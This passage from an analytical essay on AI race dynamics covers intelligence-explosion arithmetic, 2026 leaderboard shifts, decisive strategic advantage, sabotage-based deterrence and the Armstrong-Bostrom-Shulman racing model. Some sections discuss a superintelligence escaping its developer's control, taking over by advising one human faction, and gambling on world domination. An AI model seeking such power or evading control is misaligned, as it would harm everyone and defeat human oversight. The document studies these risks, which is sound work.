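If AI does all the research, each doubling in efficiency doubles the AI workforce that a company can run. It also uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. With twice the workforce to do that work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, that factor is 2, and progress soon becomes very slow. If *r* is 1, the doublings come at a steady rate, like the Busy Child's 3% steps. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the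 last. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if *r* is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this argument for Forethought in 2025. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated *r* at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gave roughly a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. A developer whose software doubles every three months would be doubling it every month after about a year and a half, or nine or ten doublings. A rival three months behind would have fallen from half the leader's level to about a sixth. But if *r* were 0.9, which is also well within that range, each doubling would take 8% longer than the last, and the same rival would gradually draw closer. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for narrower fields also fell on both sides of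 the threshold of 1, with chess software below it and computer vision above it.

This arithmetic leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips leaves each with half the computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that extra research labour can readily make up for a shortage of computing power by one method, but hardly at all by another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second method is right, the supply of chips will determine the pace of research however clever the AI researchers become. The arithmetic also applies in full only once people are no longer a bottleneck, and one of Kwa's simpler models projects that AI will automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

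Chips may still favour the leader, because a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips to train the next one. Kokotajlo (2026) notes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had continued to grow tenfold each year, into the range of $10 billion. Its programming tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after release. But followers can also buy chips with money from investors, as OpenAI does, or from an older business, as Google does.

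*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how these forces might combine. The scenario, published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithmic progress is 1.5 times the ordinary rate. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June.

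AI 2027 assumes that bottlenecks limit how much extra labour speeds up AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster. The scenario also assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and additional computing power for the rest. Since the supply of chips grows at its usual rate, a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress makes overall progress only about five times faster.

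In July 2027 the other American companies release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They are six months behind, which is within the range where they started. But if each multiplier holds until the next one replaces it, that six-month lead now represents about 28 months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace.

The authors assumed the gap of three to nine months, so the scenario cannot be evidence that a real company will have such a lead. They also warned that their forecasts for after 2026 were much less grounded. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that real events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. His median date for AI that could replace all of a company's human programmers was mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, though both had recently moved their dates earlier.

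### How followers catch up

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. OpenAI built GPT on it and beat Google to a popular chatbot by several months. Companies publish less now, but universities and developers who release their models openly still produce a good deal of useful research, which becomes available to every competitor at the same time.

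Employees also spread ideas between companies. In 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for its new superintelligence laboratory, and Altman complained that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, does not generally enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to explain aloud, and in their fictional scenario, researchers share houses with staff from rival firms.

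A rival can close the gap faster by stealing the technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of firms in China. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese agents steal an entire model by copying its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from 25 servers in under two hours. The theft erases most of OpenBrain's lead in models, although China still has fewer chips to run the stolen model on.

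A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation can cheaply bring a rival close to the leader on the tasks that the answers cover, but it won't put the rival ahead. A leader can prevent it by keeping its best model off the market, but would then give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

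Followers may catch up even if none of the leader's secrets leak, because the leader may run out of easy progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which AI speeds up research a hundredfold. The cost of training a model of a given quality might then halve every few days, but only five to ten times before levelling off. A rival three months behind would look hopelessly beaten during those few weeks. But it would reach the same plateau three months later, closing the gap unless the leader had used those months to do something the rival could not undo.

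### First place in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of nine or ten tests into an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the index at the start of September 2026 with a score of 66, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored five points lower, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Artificial Analysis then revised its scoring three times in less than a week. The two models tied at 53 on the 7 September version, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report. Anthropic's lead had disappeared in four days, although OpenAI had not released a better model.

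| 2026 | In first place | Score | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) | 66 | new model |
| 7 September | Anthropic and OpenAI (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 53 | new scoring |
| Later in September | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) | 58 | new model |
| 27 October | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) | 58 | new tests |
| 28 October | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 59 | new model |
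| By 17 November | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 65 | new model |

Leaving the tie aside, first place passed from one company to another twice in under three months. Google took it with Gemini 4 Carbon and held it for less than three weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). When Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic was first again and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, with 62. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

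These gaps can be converted into months only roughly. OpenAI's best score rose five points in the two and a half months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about two points a month. At that pace, OpenAI would take about six weeks to gain the three points by which it trails Claude Fable 5.2. Index points are not evenly spaced, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. The six-week estimate is still well short of the three to nine months that separate OpenBrain from its rivals.

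Google's record in 2026 counts against the idea that leads reinforce themselves. Early in the year, its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google then released nothing above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the tougher September tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon made up all 23 points in one release, and four weeks later Google was first. Neither the early lead nor the large deficit lasted. However, Google has more money and chips than almost any other follower could hope for. Its researchers presumably also kept working during the seven months, so some of the deficit may have reflected its release schedule.

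How far open models trail the leader depends heavily on the tests used. In August, Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was astonished that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small by current standards, had matched one of OpenAI's proprietary models on the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced new tests in October, the gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best downloadable models were 26 points behind the leader and scored lower than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

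One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. If so, the open models' scores on the older tests were inflated. The new tests may also cover things that open models do badly, such as long scientific tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro nevertheless beat every other model on one of the nine tests, which consists of tasks in a computer terminal. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind on average. A 26-point gap suggests a considerably longer lag, at least for the abilities that Artificial Analysis now tests.

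### What public rankings cannot show

An overall score hides a lot of variation. In October, six models led at least one of the nine tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch AI's own index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would care far more about software and research ability than about the average, and might name a different leader.

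Scores also depend on how much is spent per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is several times the gap between the top three companies. Claude Fable 5.2's winning score cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, about four times what Gemini 4 Neon cost for a score four points lower. A company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers at once might get more work out of the cheaper model.

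The rankings' most serious omission is the models that companies have not released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders therefore cannot use the rankings to tell which company's internal models are better, or by how much. Even a listed model may be unavailable to the public, since Google gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at launch. The rankings also omit computing power and the speed of each company's research, which would affect how long a lead lasts.

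If a developer believed that the first to build superintelligence would win everything, it would have good reason to use its best model for research and sell a weaker one. It could then be far ahead of its rivals even if the model it sold scored close to theirs.

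## Decisive strategic advantage: whether the first developer could dominate the rest

A developer that is secretly far ahead still has to use its lead to dominate the rest. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and so dictate the future. The advantage can include more than technology, but it has to be enough for "complete world domination". People often use similar terms for much weaker positions.

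| Position | What the holder can do | What everyone else can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | Set the terms in one industry | Regulate the firm, tax it or break it up | Google in web search |
| Military superiority | Win most wars | Deter an attack with nuclear weapons | The United States since 1991 |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Overcome any combination of opponents | Nothing that would stop the holder | No agreed case |
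| Singleton | Make decisions that bind the whole world | Act within the limits it sets | None |

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single world authority strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, her guide to the chapter for an online reading group, that Bostrom asks separately whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. A project might choose not to use its advantage this way. Nations could also form a singleton by treaty, even if none of them could conquer the others.

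People who want their own side to win often describe something less than domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the United States won the Gulf War and the Soviet Union collapsed, but even then the United States could not have conquered a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

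*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing it. A "strategic monopoly" would let the state overturn the nuclear balance and impose its will on its rivals. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

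An AI could also outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that if copies of the AI work for many different owners, as usually happens with new technologies, nobody controls their combined abilities. To dominate everyone else, the first developer has to get far ahead, turn its AI's abilities into power before others catch up or stop it, be willing to use that power, and keep control of its AI.

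### Getting far enough ahead

In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead would give the first project a decisive advantage depends on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes days, the first project will finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, the second project might start before the first reaches superintelligence but still be far behind at that point, because growth would be fastest at the end.

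In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute an assumption that supporters of racing seem to make, that at some level of capability an AI could dominate every rival one level below. A single step may never be large enough. On a numbered scale of AI progress, an AI at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. If so, the size of the lead matters much more than who reaches superintelligence first.

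In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy in 2014. One reader replied that the team need not outproduce the world if it could overpower a few armies or steal. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it.

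Christiano's number has fallen since then because the projects have grown. The largest technology companies now spend around $100 billion a year on data centres and equipment, so such a company would need only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion. If ability doubled every month, a 100-fold gain would take a lead of just under seven months, compared with more than 13 months for a 10,000-fold gain. However, a 100-fold gain in AI ability does not necessarily produce a 100-fold gain in output. The governments that Christiano expected to step in also have much more warning, because they already know about a company that spends $100 billion a year.

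### Turning ability into power

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive military advantage. The gain in military ability must be large and sudden, because other states could match a gradual improvement or intervene while it was under way. The AI must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities can refuse to obey.

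The need to manufacture weapons makes it difficult for the first developer to gain a sudden military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected military power and doubt that any country could quickly turn advances in AI into dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, so even a brilliant AI might have to wait for people to build these weapons.

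Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a counter-example in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. During the Second World War, the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan. Three years later the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The scenario assumes that superintelligences could convert industry in about one year, with help from investors and the government. They would start with existing car plants, which an AI company could afford. Alexander notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined. He is himself sceptical of the one-year figure.

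Suppose the figure is right, and a developer has a three-month lead. If it and its rival convert factories at the same speed, it starts and finishes three months earlier. At one bomber an hour, it would then have about 2,200 aircraft before the rival had any. The industrial delay therefore does not cancel the lead, but it does give the rival a year to watch the factories change over, with an equally good AI to help it respond for the last nine months. The rival might also have more factories. China produces roughly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, about twice the American share.

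Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle than factories. Hendrycks and colleagues list inventions that might neutralise them, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a defence that shoots down any remaining missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees. He thinks countermeasures could thwart all of these inventions, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

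Arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 300 warheads that could reach its attacker, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, three still arrive. To have even a 90% chance that none arrives, the attacker would need about a 99.965% chance of stopping each warhead, or a miss rate of about one in 2,850. It would also have to trust this figure without having used the system against a real attack.

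But this calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. A single flaw in the network that carries launch orders could disable all 300 at once. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it weakens predictions of easy victory as much as it weakens Fearon's.

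### Power without a factory

Software can spread in hours, so computer attacks avoid most of the industrial delay. Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to affect relations between states. AI has advanced especially quickly at programming, and hacking doesn't require a laboratory.

Events in 2026 partly supported his view. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a method of signing messages designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and neither attack affected any system in use.

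By December, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, the two companies announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

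American officials had issued their own warning three days earlier. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies backed the call. She explains that cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids.

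These findings are good evidence that AI research can yield strategic power directly. A developer that kept such a weakness secret might be able to exploit it until its targets replaced their cryptography for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish replacing theirs several years from now, but after the discovery they moved the date to the first half of 2027. Disclosure therefore cut the time an attacker could have had from years to months, at least against organisations that respond as quickly. How much damage an attacker could have done is unclear, because neither the companies nor the officials have named the affected systems.

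The same findings are evidence against a lone winner. Two competitors independently made discoveries of this kind at nearly the same time. The companies have not published exact dates or said whether they found the same weaknesses, so one of them may have had an important result to itself for a while. But if two companies can gain such a valuable capability within the same few months, neither can safely plan on being the only one to have it. The companies also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

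Reading a rival's messages falls far short of controlling that rival. Allied codebreakers read German messages for much of the Second World War, but the Allies still needed enormous armies and several years to win. An attack that shut down a country's power grid and nuclear command system together would be far more dangerous, but nobody has shown that AI can carry out such an attack.

### Whether anyone could stop the leader

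If the leader is a company, its own government could stop it before it became dominant. Bostrom expected that states might monitor AI projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, though they could overlook a small project that was secret from the start. The leading companies of 2026 are large and well known, and they depend on imported chips, public power grids and courts that enforce their contracts. A company that wanted to dominate the world would therefore have to overpower its government early or win its support. Alexander thinks governments would mostly support the company, for fear of falling behind a foreign rival. The contest for dominance would then be between states.

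Rival states could steal the first developer's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level protects against the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. They doubt that AI companies, which are generally thought to be at level two or three, could reach level four or five in a few months. AI might improve the companies' defences, but it would also improve the attacks.

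Katzke and Futerman turn this into a dilemma. If foreign spies can steal the leader's work, its rivals will keep up. If they cannot, the rivals may attack before the leader finishes. The leader can escape only if one of three things is true:

- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
- It can hide how close it is, despite the chips, electricity and researchers it needs. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely.
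- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Real governments may fit neither case of this dilemma. Officials might know that AI is important but not believe that it could end their country's independence, and so do nothing drastic until it was too late.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the threat of attack explicit, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. If a state loses control of a superintelligence it has built, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore want to disable the project before it is complete, and a government that expects this has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the superpowers are already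 in this position and need only recognise it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly drastic steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin with espionage. It could then use hackers or insiders to tamper with a training run, so that the finished model performed badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Moving a data centre underground would offer limited protection. Construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance which actions would trigger which responses, let others see into their data centres, and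 build them far from cities.

MAIM is harder to time than nuclear deterrence. A country can see a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, but it has to stop a superintelligence before it is built, and the decisive training run may look like any other from outside. Suppose a government considers foreign domination and nuclear war equally bad, and thinks that striking a data centre carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. Even if the strike is sure to work, it makes sense only if the government thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of leading to domination. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction will put the chance far lower, and the AI may be weeks from completion by the time they change their minds.

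Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But they allow that a government might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

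Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it forever, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one building. Eventually, developers might not need large data centres at all. They add that if AI companies learn to fix their software faster than hackers can break it, cyberattacks will stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. They still think deterrence deserves study as a way to gain time, particularly if a catastrophe or a foreign takeover seemed imminent.

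Sabotage could disrupt a leader's plans even if it fails as a policy, because a rival that sets the leader back by six months cancels a six-month lead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue persuasively that large AI projects are vulnerable to such delays, but less persuasively that every government would stay calm after discovering that someone had caused one.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

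The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Alexander regards nuclear weapons as a decisive strategic advantage that America chose not to use, although the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. Hendrycks and colleagues add that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. If Alexander is right, a leader might gain the power to dominate the world and not use it.

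The United States probably did not have that power. It had the components for only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences. One reader of Grace's guide noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that Stalin would have answered the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. American bombs evidently did not deter the Soviet government from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, and the Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

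For most of those four years, the United States probably had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon without having a decisive strategic advantage, so its restraint is weak evidence about what a country that had such an advantage would do. An atomic war would also have killed millions, whereas Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might bring about a "bloodless regime change". A leader that hesitated to use bombs might find regime change of that kind much easier to justify, particularly if it expected a rival to catch up within months and do the same to it.

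The Spanish conquests are the favourite example on the other side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Both commanders were willing to use whatever advantage they had. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower its rivals as thoroughly as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs.

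Readers of Grace's guide disputed how much of that advantage was technological. Smallpox killed vast numbers of people, including an Aztec emperor, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. This is a good answer, and it implies that a much smaller advantage than the one Bostrom describes might be enough if the opponents are divided.

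The comparison with the Spanish conquests fails because an AI leader's main rivals would have nearly the same technology and a good idea of what was coming. The Aztecs had never heard of Spain and could not buy, steal or quickly copy its ships and steel. Even with their advantages, the Spanish took until 1572 to defeat the last independent Inca state.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a machine might be more willing than people to use a decisive advantage, including that people dislike large risks. Another reader of Grace's guide imagined a plan with a 50% chance of bringing world domination and a 50% chance of destroying whoever tried it. The American government would almost certainly have rejected such a plan. A machine that cared only about the average result might accept it if it valued domination highly enough.

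### Whether the developer or its machine would win

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating even if its supporters are right about what the winner would gain. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, but a developer that lost control of such a system would then face something that could defeat its own. A more powerful system would give the winner a larger advantage but would also make losing control more dangerous.

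Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely in the cases where a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. To provide that advantage, it must beat every rival army and advanced AI that exists at the time. They think this would take an extremely rapid rise in ability, since rivals could match or interrupt a slow one. A rapid rise leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the machine, and methods that worked on earlier models may fail on a far more capable one. The race also draws people and computing power away from work on control. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

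The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. It assumes that if one project gets far enough ahead to dominate, either the developer or its machine will do so, depending on whether the developer keeps control.

| Rise in ability | Chance that one project gets far enough ahead | Chance that it keeps control | Developer dominates | Machine dominates | Nobody dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
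| Slow | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Fast | 40% | 60% | 24% | 16% | 60% |
| Very fast | 80% | 30% | 24% | 56% | 20% |

Going from fast to very fast progress doubles the chance that somebody dominates, but the entire increase is in the machine's chance. The developer's chance stays the same, though with other numbers it could rise or fall. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on control becoming much harder as progress speeds up, and researchers disagree about how much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are at the pessimistic end, think people will very probably lose control if they start a full-speed cycle of AI improving AI with today's safeguards.

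Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to race, partly for safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it. A country with a year's lead can spend several months fixing a dangerous model and still finish first, while a country level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped. The leader could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

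This is a serious reply, because the length of the lead affects how much time there is for safety work. It also fits how some companies expect to do that work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI once planned to build an AI as good at safety research as a human expert and use it to help control its successors. If such AIs worked ten times as fast as people, they could do 30 months of human research in three months. However, the developer would be relying on AIs that it did not yet know it could trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study and use each model before the next replaces it.

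Aschenbrenner's leader also needs its lead both for safety work and for staying ahead militarily. If it is six months ahead and spends three of them on safety, its new weapons will arrive three months before its rival's instead of six. Rivals hide their best models, so the leader may not know how far ahead it is. If it is cautious, it will want to keep some months in reserve, which leaves even less time for safety. The plan works best with a lead of a year or more, which is rare among today's AI companies.

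Rendall and colleagues also raise political objections. They think Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack before the United States had finished, and that America could then intimidate or disarm it at an acceptable cost. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", but Rendall and colleagues say it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner could still be right that a lead would be useful, but this objection shows that a lead offers no protection unless whoever holds it intends to slow down.

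Even if the developer keeps control of the machine, very few people might hold that control. Grace's guide distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who direct it, and thousands of engineers could build a machine that a handful of executives or officials control. Katzke and Futerman point out that a machine able to overpower foreign armies would also give this group a decisive advantage over its own country, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to prevent this, but its checks depend on courts, legislators and soldiers being able to refuse an order, and a government with such a machine might no longer need their cooperation.

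## Trading safety for speed: the basic model of the race

A race can make AI more dangerous even if nobody ends up dominating the world, because developers decide how careful to be before they know who will win. In the earlier example, the two firms could only run their safety tests or skip them for a fixed gain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose any level of safety and calculated how much competition would lower it. Many later models build on this model or try to correct it.

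### The rules

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety reduces its speed by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI and the others stop. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

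A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, but if *e* = 1, the pure winner-take-all case, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses complete safety, for a score of 0.5. Its rival has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.6. The less capable team wins, and there is a 40% chance of disaster. Reducing safety can add at most 1 to a score, so it matters less when μ is large and teams' capabilities typically differ by several points.

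### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Since all *n* teams are in the same position, they choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. That level depends on what one team would gain by cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. With two teams, the cut changes the result only if the rival's capability exceeds the team's own by less than ε, which has a probability of about ε/μ. This probability is the same for any number of teams. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ.

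The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, the expected loss is ε/*n*. If the gain is larger than the loss, every team cuts its safety further, and if the loss is larger, every team adds some back. They settle where the two are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. When *e* = 1 and μ = 2, it gives exactly 1 for two teams, so there is no risk of disaster. For five teams it gives 0.4, so the risk is 60%. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it worries less about what would happen if it won.

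All five teams would be better off if they all chose complete safety. Each would have a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 1, so its expected payoff would be 0.2 rather than the current 0.08. But if only one team returned to complete safety, it would win about 3% of the time and its expected payoff would be about 0.03. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%, with the same technology and number of teams.

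### Why knowledge raises the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) in equilibrium, again with a limit of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, this is half its capability. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they will win only if their rivals are even weaker. The more capable of two teams wins, and when μ = 2 its capability averages 4/3. Its safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 33%.

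Strong teams do not make up for this, even though they are more careful than they would be in ignorance. They give up part of their advantage for safety, which pushes the scores closer together. In the two-team example, scores spread over a range of 2 when teams are ignorant, but only 1 when they know their own capability. A small cut in safety is therefore more likely to move a team ahead of its rival.

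If every team knows every capability, safety depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or chooses complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

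Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.2, a gap of 0.3. At *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.75. With two teams and μ = 2, the gap is less than 1, and so too small for full safety, in three-quarters of races, and the average risk is 42%.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

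| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
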